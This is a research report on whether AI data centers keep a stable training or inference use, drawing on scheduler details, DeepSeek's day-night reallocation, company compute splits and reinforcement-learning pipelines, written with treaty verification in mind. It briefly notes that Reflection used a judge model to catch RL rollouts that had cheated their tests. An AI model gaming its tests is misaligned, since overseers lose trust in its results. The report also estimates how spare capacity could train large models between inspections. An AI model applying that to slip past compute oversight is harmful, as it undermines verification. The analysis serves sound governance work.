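# Whether training versus inference is a stable property of an AI facility

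## What it means to call a site a training or an inference facility

An AI data center holds thousands of accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Its operator can use them for training or inference. *Training* is computing that changes a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that turn an input into an output. *Inference* is running a model with its weights fixed to produce output, regardless of who or what uses that output. Outside observers often describe a data center as a training site or an inference site. In this report, that description is the site's use label.

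Market analysts use the label to forecast where companies will build. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* associates training with large, high-density campuses and inference with sites in or near cities, where delays are short, and projects that inference will make up more than half of all AI computing by 2030. Grid planners want the label because training and inference load the power grid differently. The chips in a large training run speed up and pause together within seconds, while demand for inference rises and falls with customers' daily use.

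The distinction matters more to governments and treaty designers. *Beyond Training* (2026) traces existing policy's focus on training to a period when training compute was what produced capable models. Some rules therefore apply only above a compute threshold, a stated amount of computing, and someone has to decide which computing counts towards it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines what cloud companies could do for regulators, divides this task into workload classification (identifying what kind of computing a customer's chips are doing) and compute accounting (estimating how much computing they do). A treaty could depend even more on classification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds while allowing inference, which could work only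 if inspectors could distinguish the two on the hardware they monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises doubts about whether the boundary will hold as developers get more capability out of inference itself.

### What the chips do

Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. A language model learns to predict the next token in text that has been cut into tokens (words or parts of words). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides the work of a single chip into three steps. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers to get predictions. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers from the error in those predictions and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly.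 In the optimisation step, it uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The chip then repeats the three steps with the next batch.

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains the simplest way to train on many chips. Every chip keeps a full copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch, so each ends the backward pass with different gradients. Before any weights change, the chips combine their gradients over the network (engineers call this an AllReduce) so that all copies of the model change in the same way. Large models do not fit on one chip, so in practice operators also split the weights, and the chips have to exchange pieces of the model or of its intermediate results during the forward pass as well. A pretraining cluster needs a fast network because its chips repeatedly wait for data from each other.

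Serving is inference that answers users or customers, with no backward pass, gradients or weight update. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* divides it into two phases. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. During generation, they produce the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A chip in generation spends much of its time fetching weights and cached results from memory while its arithmetic units sit partly idle. Operators counter this by batching requests, but on Google's TPU v5e it takes about 240 simultaneous requests before arithmetic rather than memory limits the main matrix multiplications. Training has no user waiting for a reply, and it rarely has this memory problem because it reuses the same weights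 over an enormous batch.

Training and inference also need very different amounts of memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, How To Scale Your Model estimates that training might take 40 GB for the parameters, 100 GB for the optimiser's running records and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results, spread over many chips. Inference needs 26 GB for the weights, plus 6.7 GB of cache for each sequence of 8,192 tokens.

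Much inference does not serve customers. Developers also run models to test them, to write synthetic data for later models, and to generate rollouts. A rollout is a model's attempt at a task during reinforcement learning (RL), the form of training in which a grader scores the attempts and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating a rollout involves the same prefill and token-by-token generation as answering a customer.

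### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters that take part in processing the token. Each parameter accounts for two operations because the chip multiplies it by one number and adds the product to a running sum.

The backward pass costs twice as much, because each layer now needs two products of the same size. One gives the gradient for the layer's own weights. The other gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in order to compute its own gradients. Each product takes another $2N$, so that

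$$\text{inference} \approx 2N \text{ per token}, \qquad \text{training} \approx 2N + 4N = 6N \text{ per token}.$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) uses both figures, and *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, derives them from the matrix algebra.

In these rules, $N$ counts only active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, and the blocks it skips do not count. The rules also leave out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, so $2N$ is an underestimate for very long inputs. The arithmetic attention requires per token grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model finds that it exceeds the rest of the arithmetic once the text is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or around 64,000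 tokens for a width of 8,000.

How To Scale Your Model calculates that training Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes $6 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At $2N$ FLOP per token for inference, where $N$ is the number of parameters, the same compute would let the trained model process 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

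FLOP are a poor measure of how a site spends its time. Suppose a site gives half its chips to training, where they run at 40% of their peak rate, and half to generation, where they run at 10%. Training then uses half the chips but accounts for 80% of the FLOP. These percentages are invented, but the memory bottleneck in generation does make its share of the FLOP smaller than its share of the chips. Accelerator-hours are a better measure of what a site is busy with, where one accelerator-hour is one accelerator occupied for one hour.

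### Design, present use, capability, purpose

Calling a site a training facility can mean any of four things, and a site may fit some of them but not others. For example, the owner of a hypothetical campus of 100,000 accelerators connected every chip with a fast network so that a single pretraining run could use the whole site. Two years later, 30% of the month's accelerator-hours go to pretraining and other weight updates, 45% to rollouts and synthetic data for the next model, and 25% to answering customers' requests.

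| What the label refers to | The question behind it | Answer for the invented campus |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What did the builders intend? | Training |
| Present use | Where do most accelerator-hours go? | Inference (70%) |
| Capability | What could the operator run there? | Either |
| Purpose | What is the output for? | Making models (75%) |

So an analyst with the building plans would write "training", an engineer with the job schedule would write "inference", and both would be right.

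The four answers rely on different evidence. Plans and equipment orders can show what a site was designed for. Its capability depends on how many chips it has, how they are connected and how long one user can hold them. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a cloud company's billing records already contain the chips a customer requested and the hours of use, which is enough to work out whether the customer could have run a pretraining job of a given size. Further evidence is needed to show that the customer did run it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed an unanswered question about capability: which chip specifications best indicate suitability for training or for inference.

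Purpose is the awkward criterion because it may leave no trace in the hardware. A chip can do exactly the same work whether it is generating a page of synthetic text for a training set or for a customer. Regulators have used purpose anyway. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European guidelines count generating synthetic data towards a model's training compute, although no weights change during generation. On the invented campus, that rule would move part of the 45% from inference to training. If the owner began selling the synthetic text, the purpose would change even though the chips were doing the same work.

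The training share also depends on how "training" is defined. *Governing Through the Cloud* divides AI work into design, training, enhancement and deployment. It uses "training" only for pretraining and puts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) under enhancement, so an observer who follows that scheme would report a training share of less than 30% for the campus. If training means any computing that changes weights, the 30% includes fine-tuning.

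### From one operation to a whole company

The label also means different things at different scales. It does not apply to a single multiplication. The forward pass at the start of a training step involves much the same arithmetic as the prefill of a long prompt, so an observer who saw only that arithmetic could not tell which it was.

The labels "training" and "inference" fit individual jobs best. *Governing Through the Cloud* defines a workload as a computational task, meaning a specific piece of software that runs on a given set of hardware. Such a workload usually either updates a model's weights or leaves them unchanged. RL is the main exception, since a single RL job includes both rollouts and weight updates. A chip's label depends on the job it is running and lasts only until that job ends.

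Labeling a building, campus or company as training or inference describes its total use, which can hide a lot of variation within it. If a campus has two equal buildings, one used only for training and the other only for inference, each building has a clear label, but the campus is split 50/50 and has no meaningful one. If the operator swaps the buildings' roles, both building labels change but the campus split doesn't. Similarly, a company can move training from one campus to another without changing its overall split. On a campus with several tenants, it's possible that nobody knows the total, because each tenant sees only its own jobs. A claim that "the site's use is stable" therefore can't be checked until it specifies whether it refers to a building, a campus or a company's facilities as a whole.

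### When a label counts as stable

For a chosen unit, let $H_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $H_{\text{inf}}(t)$ be the accelerator-hours that went to training and to inference over a fixed window ending at time $t$. The training share is

$$s(t) = \frac{H_{\text{train}}(t)}{H_{\text{train}}(t) + H_{\text{inf}}(t)}.$$

The label is stable over a period if $s(t)$ stays on one side of a stated threshold throughout. The calculation excludes idle chips. It counts rollouts as inference, so the invented campus has $s = 0.30$. Anyone interested in purpose can instead compute the share of hours that go into making models, which is 0.75 for the same campus, and apply the same test.

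Whether a site's label is stable can depend on the window used to measure its training share. A site that serves customers for 14 hours a day and trains during the 10 quiet hours has a training share of about 0.42 every week, so with a threshold of one half, it keeps its inference label. With a one-hour window, the label changes twice a day.

Where to draw the line between a training and an inference facility depends on what the label is for. A line at half of the site's computing suits an analyst who wants to know what the site mainly does. An agreement that forbids large training runs would need a line close to zero, because even a small share of a large site's chips can do a great deal of computing. If the invented campus used 5% of its chips for training, any analyst would call it an inference facility, but that share is 5,000 chips. If each has a peak rate of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second,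 roughly that of an Nvidia H100, and training achieves 40% of the peak, those chips deliver about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a year, ten times the estimate for training Llama 3 70B.

A past record of $s(t)$ does not show how long the latest observation will stay true. Judging that requires two quantities. Let $\tau$ be the time the operator needs to move enough accelerators from one kind of work to the other for $s(t)$ to cross the line, and let $\Delta$ be the time between observations. If the change takes six months of rewiring, an observer who checks monthly has a good chance of catching it in progress. If it takes two days, the site can cross the line and come back several times between checks, so two matching observations are weak evidence about the weeks in between. A site at 52% will usually have a shorter $\tau$ than a site at 95%, because it needs to move far fewer chips to cross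 the line.

A short $\tau$ does not by itself make a label unstable. An operator who could switch the whole site to training within days may still have customers to serve every day of the year, so $s(t)$ may hardly change. An analyst forecasting demand can reasonably rely on that pattern, but a treaty inspector has to plan around $\tau$, because a party that means to cheat will abandon the pattern when it suits.

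## Moving the same machines between training and serving within days

An operator who controls every chip in a cluster can switch what the cluster is used for without changing the hardware. The switch is made in the scheduler, the program that queues jobs and assigns machines to them, so $\tau$, the time needed to change a site's label, can be as short as a few hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such scheduler in detail, along with the losses from interruptions. Beam is Reflection's first language model with openly released weights.

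### How a scheduler reassigns a machine

Each job in Reflection's queue specifies how many machines it needs, in what size of block (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 machines, for example), and how healthy they must be. The scheduler assigns machines to jobs in a single order set by quotas and priorities. When a higher-ranked job needs machines that a lower-ranked one occupies, the scheduler preempts the lower-ranked job, either moving it elsewhere or stopping it.

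Before machines switch from training to serving, the training program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, the optimiser state and its position in the training data, so that it can resume later. A full pretraining checkpoint for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, took up 7.7 TB. Reflection saved one every 250 steps and wrote it to storage in the background while training continued. An operator who plans a switch can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost no progress, while a sudden stop loses every step since the last save.

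The scheduler then ends the training program, which frees the chips' memory, and starts the serving software, which loads the weights of whichever model customers are using. Serving doesn't need the optimiser's records, so at one byte per parameter, each serving copy of a model of Beam's size has to load about 0.5 TB. Once the new servers pass their health checks, they start receiving customers' requests.

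To return the machines to training, the operator stops sending them new requests and lets those in progress finish. The training program then starts, the chips reconnect to each other, and the program reads the checkpoint and continues from the recorded place in the data.

When machines move back from serving to training, a large training job can't restart on whatever number of chips happens to be free. Its weights are split across a fixed arrangement of machines, so it needs a block of the same size and shape, or else the operator has to split the model again. Reflection re-split its model in its later reinforcement-learning run, resizing the training part across five arrangements without losing any training state. Small jobs are much easier to fit into gaps. Even on a cluster built around one big run, Reflection gave the main job 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as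 spares, which ran lower-priority work until the main job needed them.

### DeepSeek's days and nights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek moves machines between serving and training every day, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, an English repost of the company's account of how it serves its V3 and R1 models. Demand is high during the day and low at night, so DeepSeek serves on all of its nodes (servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each) by day and uses some of them for research and training at night. Over 24 hours on 27–28 February 2025, serving occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average.

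Atlas Cloud, a cloud vendor, reproduces the same text and figures. Both copies list the 24-hour period as noon to noon Beijing time, but the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported midnight to midnight. The difference matters little because either period covers one full day and night.

In GPUs, the figures are

$$278 \times 8 = 2{,}224 \text{ at peak}, \qquad 226.75 \times 8 = 1{,}814 \text{ on average},$$

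and the gap between them over a day is

$$(2{,}224 - 1{,}814) \times 24 = 9{,}840 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

This is about 18% of what the 2,224 GPUs could have supplied in a day. DeepSeek's cost figure matches: it put the daily cost of serving at $87,072, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, which is 43,536 GPU-hours or 1,814 GPUs running all day. (This only shows that the arithmetic is consistent, because DeepSeek presumably computed the cost from the same average.)

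If the 278 nodes were the whole pool, training received at most 9,840 GPU-hours that day, or 0.18 of the pool's total. The true figure was probably lower, because DeepSeek grouped research with training and much of research is inference. With a threshold of one half, the pool would count as inference for that day.

The label is less certain from hour to hour, because a peak and an average don't determine how far serving fell at night. If DeepSeek released the machines evenly over a ten-hour night, 984 GPUs, or 44% of the pool, switched to research and training. If it released them for less than about 8.8 hours, more than half of the pool switched, and someone who looked only at night could have called it a research and training cluster.

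An 18% share also matters for any rule that sets its threshold close to zero. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100-class chip in training (40% of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second), the 9,840 GPU-hours released each night come to about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Over a year, that adds up to $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, around four-fifths of the estimate for training Llama 3 70B. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that all the released hours go to training and that restarting each night loses no computing time. Still, a pool of this size could serve customers every day and train a large model at night in not much more than a year.

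Two features of DeepSeek's system probably make the daily change easier. First, DeepSeek serves its models in the same number formats it uses for training, 8-bit for the matrix multiplications and 16-bit for the core of attention, on GPUs that can handle both training and serving. Second, the service is divided into separate units, each with four nodes for prefill or 18 for generation, so it can presumably shrink by whole units while the rest keep answering requests.

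I am more cautious about applying the case to the largest sites. It is one company's description of one day, and the pool was about a third the size of the cluster Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

### What a switch costs

Reflection's records of restarts after faults are a rough guide to how long a planned switch would take. During Beam's pretraining on 6,144 GPUs, the job restarted 103 times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median of 9.7 minutes from the fault to the first resumed training step. Detecting the fault, shutting the job down and rescheduling it took 5.5 minutes of this, and starting the training program took the other 4.2 minutes.

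The job then took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its steady efficiency, and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total. Reading the saved state back may be a small part of the delay. In one restart that Reflection timed during reinforcement learning, it took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed step.

A planned switch should avoid some of the time lost in these restarts, because there is no fault to detect and the operator can save a checkpoint right before stopping. But it also has to load different software and weights, whereas a restart after a fault puts the same program back on mostly the same machines, where some of the files it needs are already stored. A machine leaving the service also has to finish its open requests first. An hour is therefore a reasonable guess for the time lost in a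 switch, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

An hour lost to restarting matters less the longer the machines stay in their new job. It is at most 10% of a ten-hour night, which in the DeepSeek example would be 984 of the 9,840 GPU-hours. It is about 2% of a two-day stay and 0.3% of a two-week one. Beam's pretraining also restarted about five times a day because of faults, so one planned handover each night would have added about a fifth to the interruptions Reflection already had. On this evidence, restarts are a reason not to switch every hour or two, but hardly a reason not to switch every few days.

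The first switch on a cluster takes longer than later ones. Before committing the full cluster to a launch, Reflection ran the final software at reduced scale and checked its speed, memory use and training error against expectations. When it moved work between clusters, it also compared the errors step by step to make sure the new hardware gave equivalent results. But an operator can do this preparation in advance on a few machines, so an outside observer watching for a change of use may see nothing until the last hour.

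Pretraining clusters also do other things in the middle of a run. Reflection used the Beam cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, or about 8% of the time. If that involved all 6,144 GPUs, it was around 250,000 GPU-hours, 25 times DeepSeek's daily gap. The other purposes may well have been tests or maintenance, so this is weak evidence that anyone moves a pretraining cluster to serving, though it is better evidence that a cluster's use on a single day can be unrepresentative.

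### Fleets that operators describe as interchangeable

Larger companies have also told investors that they can move computing between uses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its S-1, the prospectus required for a public share sale in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes this line and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing between training, research and serving.

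The same filing describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This software chooses which workloads to run on which chips, across accelerators from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and across several cloud companies. Anthropic says that it took years of significant investment to build. SpaceX similarly says in its own S-1, quoted by Willison (2026), that it can use its computing for its own models, such as Grok 5, while renting some capacity to outside customers.

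These statements show that the companies want flexibility and have paid for it, but not how often a given machine switches between training and serving. The description in the filing would be accurate even if Anthropic's software kept every training job on one set of chips and every customer request on another.

### How company-wide splits have moved

Spending figures show how much whole companies devote to each kind of work. Most come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which compiles company filings and press reports. In the table, R&D (research and development) includes training.

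| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At least 66% | Tom's Hardware |
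| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

OpenAI went from spending nearly three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D to spending about half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the same shift. The 2024 figures are less certain because they come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, with the last quarter projected. In addition, $2 billion of the R&D total depends on Epoch AI's assumption about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

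Anthropic's compute spending shifted the other way, away from inference. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 44% of that spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Including free users of Claude raises those upper limits to about 49% and 34%. So an observer could not have inferred the direction of Anthropic's shift from OpenAI's, or from forecasts like McKinsey's that inference will come to dominate the industry.

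Growth alone can explain these shifts, because a company's split can change a lot while each of its older sites keeps the same label. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, but R&D's share fell because spending on inference rose much faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing rate) over 2025. Every accelerator used for R&D in 2024 could have stayed in that use. Anthropic's spending on serving also more than doubled between the two half-years, even as serving's share shrank.

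The splits also classify computing by purpose, and R&D includes work that doesn't change weights. Anthropic's R&D figure, for example, includes its staff's use of Claude. The share of computing that changes weights is therefore lower than the R&D share, but these accounts don't give the difference.

Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models. Experiments are often small enough to pause or to run on whatever machines are free, so a developer with many experiments queued can run them on spare serving capacity overnight, even if its main pretraining run could not use that capacity.

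### What keeps machines where they are

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the company's own priorities can limit reallocation. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. When this happens, it buys short-term computing, which usually costs more per unit. Yet according to figures in Tom's Hardware, it put at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into training, research and internal use. It could presumably have served more customers by moving machines from research, but it chose to keep developing new models. A split based on such a choice may last for years or change as soon as management decides otherwise.

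Promises to customers are a firmer limit. A company that guarantees a certain speed or availability needs enough machines for its busiest hour, plus a reserve for failures. It can move spare machines to training at quiet times only if it can get them back before demand returns. DeepSeek's arrangement works because demand follows a predictable daily cycle. A service whose demand jumps without warning has to keep more machines on standby, and any work it runs on them has to be easy to interrupt. Some customers also reserve capacity for their sole use, and the operator may not be allowed to use it for other work even when it is idle.

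Developers don't always control the machines that serve their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may lack operational control over this computing and so be unable to reallocate it to research. Epoch AI estimates that such hosting made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025, and its high estimate for Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models is about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

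This restricts the developer but not necessarily the site. Microsoft could stop serving OpenAI's models on some of its machines and train its own models there, if its commitments to customers allow it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns of a related risk in its prospectus, that suppliers that also compete with it could put their own computing needs first. An observer therefore has to know who controls the scheduler to judge how stable a cloud site's training or inference label is. The scheduler may be controlled by neither the company whose model runs there nor the company that pays for the chips.

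Long rental contracts mostly fix who the tenant is, rather than how the site is used. The terms that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic's deals cover hardware, amounts, dates and grounds for cancellation, and none of them commits the capacity to training or to serving. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, so it has a reason to fill them with whatever work it has. A long contract may therefore make switching between training and serving more likely.

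Taking the machines back from a tenant is much slower than rescheduling them. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX allow either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Its agreement with Microsoft runs until May 2033, and Anthropic can leave early only if Microsoft fails to fix a breach or to deliver part of the capacity. Until those dates, nothing in the listed terms prevents Anthropic from moving the rented chips between training and serving as often as its scheduler allows.

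## How reinforcement learning puts inference inside training

Reinforcement learning (RL) mixes training and inference within a single job, because the model generates the data it then trains on. A site running RL therefore does both without its scheduler replacing one job with another. For some models, RL now takes more computing than pretraining. To train Beam, Reflection used about twice as many GPU-days on RL as on pretraining, and most of the GPUs used for RL were doing inference.

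### One step, from old weights to new

An RL run repeats a loop many times. At the start of each step, the trainer (the group of chips that updates the weights) sends the current weights to the rollout workers (chips running inference software). These workers use the same inference engines that companies use to serve customers, as Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

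A controller then picks $B$ tasks and the model makes $G$ attempts at each, so the step produces $B \times G$ rollouts. A typical batch for a model with 32 billion parameters is about 8,000 rollouts, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

On many tasks the model also uses tools. For a programming task, the model writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. Reflection's sandboxes for Beam ran on more than 20 clusters in four regions, and the company scaled them separately from its GPUs.

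In the next step, scoring, a program may run tests on the model's code or compare its answer with a known one. For some tasks, Reflection also used a separate judge model to review the rollouts that passed and catch any that had cheated the tests. The judge's weights stay fixed, so running it is inference too.

The trainer then turns the scores into changes to the weights. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, it compares the score $r$ of each rollout with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for the same task:

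$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The trainer makes rollouts with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely, using the same forward pass, backward pass and optimisation step as in pretraining. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, $A$ is zero for all of them and they contribute nothing to the update, although generating them took as much computing as usual. Once the update is complete, the trainer sends out the new weights and the next step begins.

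In the simplest version of this loop, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took longer than an hour, and in about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Reflection therefore let the trainer use the finished rollouts while the unfinished ones continued under the new weights. A single rollout could contain tokens from several versions of the model, and on average the tokens were five versions old when the trainer used them.

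### Who does what on which chips

In early RL systems, every GPU generated rollouts, then every GPU trained, and then they all switched back to generating. Yang, Li and Wen (2026) timed this arrangement in *CTRL*, using an 8-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia RTX 4090s. Generation took 56% of each step, training 39%, and switching between them 5%.

These switches take far less time than moving a large cluster between jobs, because both programs are already in place on the machine. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE* that switching took between 0.2% and 3.6% of GPU time in small clusters of four to eight GPUs. Waiting took much more, up to 30% of GPU time, because GPUs that had finished their own rollouts sat idle until the slowest one was done. TIDE starts training on those GPUs while the others are still generating, so part of the cluster is training and part is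 doing inference, all for the same step of the same job.

Large developers can instead keep separate pools of GPUs for generation and training, and run both continuously. At its largest, Reflection's system had 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, with 110,000 rollouts in progress. Sending new weights from the training pool to the inference pool took about 12 seconds. Each chip is clearly used for either training or inference until the operator moves GPUs between the pools, but the right balance depends on the tasks. Reflection's ratio varied from 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for each training GPU during the campaign. A poor balance leaves chips idle. When Yang and colleagues split four H100s evenly between generation and training, the GPUs were active only 83% of the time.

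Their own system runs generation and training on every chip at once. Generation mostly reads memory while training mostly does arithmetic, so the two can share a GPU without interfering with each other much. On H100s, the units that do matrix arithmetic were active 10% of the time during generation alone, 56% during training alone, and 51% when the two ran together. A chip running both can't be accurately labeled "training" or "inference" even at a single moment. This is still a research system on a few GPUs, but it shows that the label can fail even for an individual chip running an individual job, where it had seemed most reliable.

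### Rollouts at another site

The two pools can be in different buildings. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes rollout workers sending a small amount of data, text and scores, to the trainer, which sends back a large amount of data in the form of new weights. A remote site can therefore generate rollouts if the operator can get the weights there before they are too old to be useful.

An early documented case is the RL run that Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a trainer on central machines and rollout workers around the world. Anyone could contribute a machine, and some contributors could use consumer-grade GPUs. The rollout workers, which ran inference, did most of the computing.

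Prime Intellect sent the weights through relay servers on the ordinary web. The software cut each new version into pieces so that workers could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. The workers kept generating with older weights in the meantime. Relays stored only the last five versions to save disk space. Deleting earlier versions did little harm, because rollouts from outdated versions were usually of no use to the trainer. Since the company didn't control the contributors' machines, it also checked each rollout against a compact record of the model's internal calculations to catch workers that had run a different model. Machines could join or leave the pool without stopping the run.

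Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has since used remote rollouts for a commercial model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes inference on clusters in the United States and Europe, run with the inference company Fireworks AI. At every training step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model, with no direct connection to the training cluster. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes grail, a system whose rollout workers are spread across the world and receive their updates over the public internet.

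Sending only the changed weights greatly shortens the transfer. A full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 64 GB, which takes 51 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Beam at the same precision is about 1 TB and would take over 13 minutes. But *AReaL-DTE* (2026) confirms that one RL step alters only a small fraction of the stored values that rollout workers use. *SparseRL-Sync* sends only those changes, which shrinks the transfer by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression, and gives the workers exactly the same weights as a full copy would. If Beam's updates shrank as much, they would cross the same link in 8 to 25 seconds, close to the 12 seconds that Reflection needed inside its own system.

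Measured transfer times between data centers are also short, though for a much smaller model. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test of a 9-billion-parameter model with 16 training GPUs in one data center and 8 rollout GPUs in another. With a standard method, each rollout GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. When one pair of GPUs fetched the weights and the rest copied them locally, that pair waited 2.5 seconds and the others waited 0.45 seconds.

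*Laminar* (2025) describes broadcasting a 72-billion-parameter model to 127 machines inside one cluster in less than 1.6 seconds. Distance adds delay, but the same paper reports that a rollout takes hundreds to thousands of seconds, so a few extra seconds per update matter little, especially if the workers keep generating while they wait. Very large models on slow links are harder, and *AuroraRL* (2026) identifies the frequent transfer of weights as the bottleneck in those cases.

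### Beam's GPU-days

Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and its main RL campaign used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. In GPU-days, this gives

$$6{,}144 \times 21.9 \approx 134{,}600, \qquad 10{,}500 \times 28 = 294{,}000.$$

With $r$ inference GPUs for every training GPU, the inference share of the campaign is $r/(1+r)$. Reflection's range of 3.9 to 5.4 therefore means that

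$$\frac{3.9}{4.9} \approx 80\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{5.4}{6.4} \approx 84\%$$

of the RL GPUs were doing inference. The largest configuration, with 8,576 inference GPUs out of 10,496, falls in the middle at 82%.

Inference then accounts for 234,000 to 248,000 GPU-days, or 55% to 58% of the total of about 428,600 for both stages. The developer ran this inference before the finished model served any customers.

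This calculation assumes that the campaign lasted exactly 28 days, that all 10,500 GPUs were in use throughout, and that the ratio applies to every one of them. If "about four weeks" means anything from 25 to 31 days, the range widens to 53–60%. The GPU count matters more, because the largest configuration may not have run the whole time. Inference would fall below half if the campaign used less than about 67% to 77% of the assumed 294,000 GPU-days, depending on the ratio.

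The calculation also leaves out midtraining, the stage between pretraining and RL in which Reflection taught the model to handle long texts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists about 94 hours of it. If all 6,144 GPUs took part, midtraining would add 24,000 GPU-days of training and lower the inference share to 52–55%. Inference remains a narrow majority under most of these assumptions, but I would not rely heavily on that result.

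The change from one stage to the next is much more certain. If a single campus had hosted both stages, its training share $s$ would have been close to 1 during pretraining and between 0.16 and 0.20 during RL. An observer would have seen a training site become an inference site within weeks, although the operator was working on the same model throughout.

### How much of a step goes to generation

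Most other studies report the share of time in each RL step that goes to rollouts, rather than the number of GPUs. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest shares, for 32-billion-parameter models trained with verl, a common open-source RL program. The table lists these with results from other setups in which training waits for generation to finish.

| Study | Model and task | Response length, in tokens | Rollout share of time |
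|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | Up to 16K | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | Up to 16K | 84% |
| He and colleagues | 32B | Up to 32K or more | Over 95% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Typical production jobs | Varied | 70–80% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B on four A800s, mathematics | Mean 658 | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B on four A800s, mathematics with reasoning | Mean 9,405 | 70% |
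| Yang and colleagues | 14B on four H100s, mathematics with reasoning | Mean 8,516 | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8B on four RTX 4090s, short code problems | Mean 70 | 32% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production traces | Shorter answers | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production traces with long reasoning | Longer answers | 58% |

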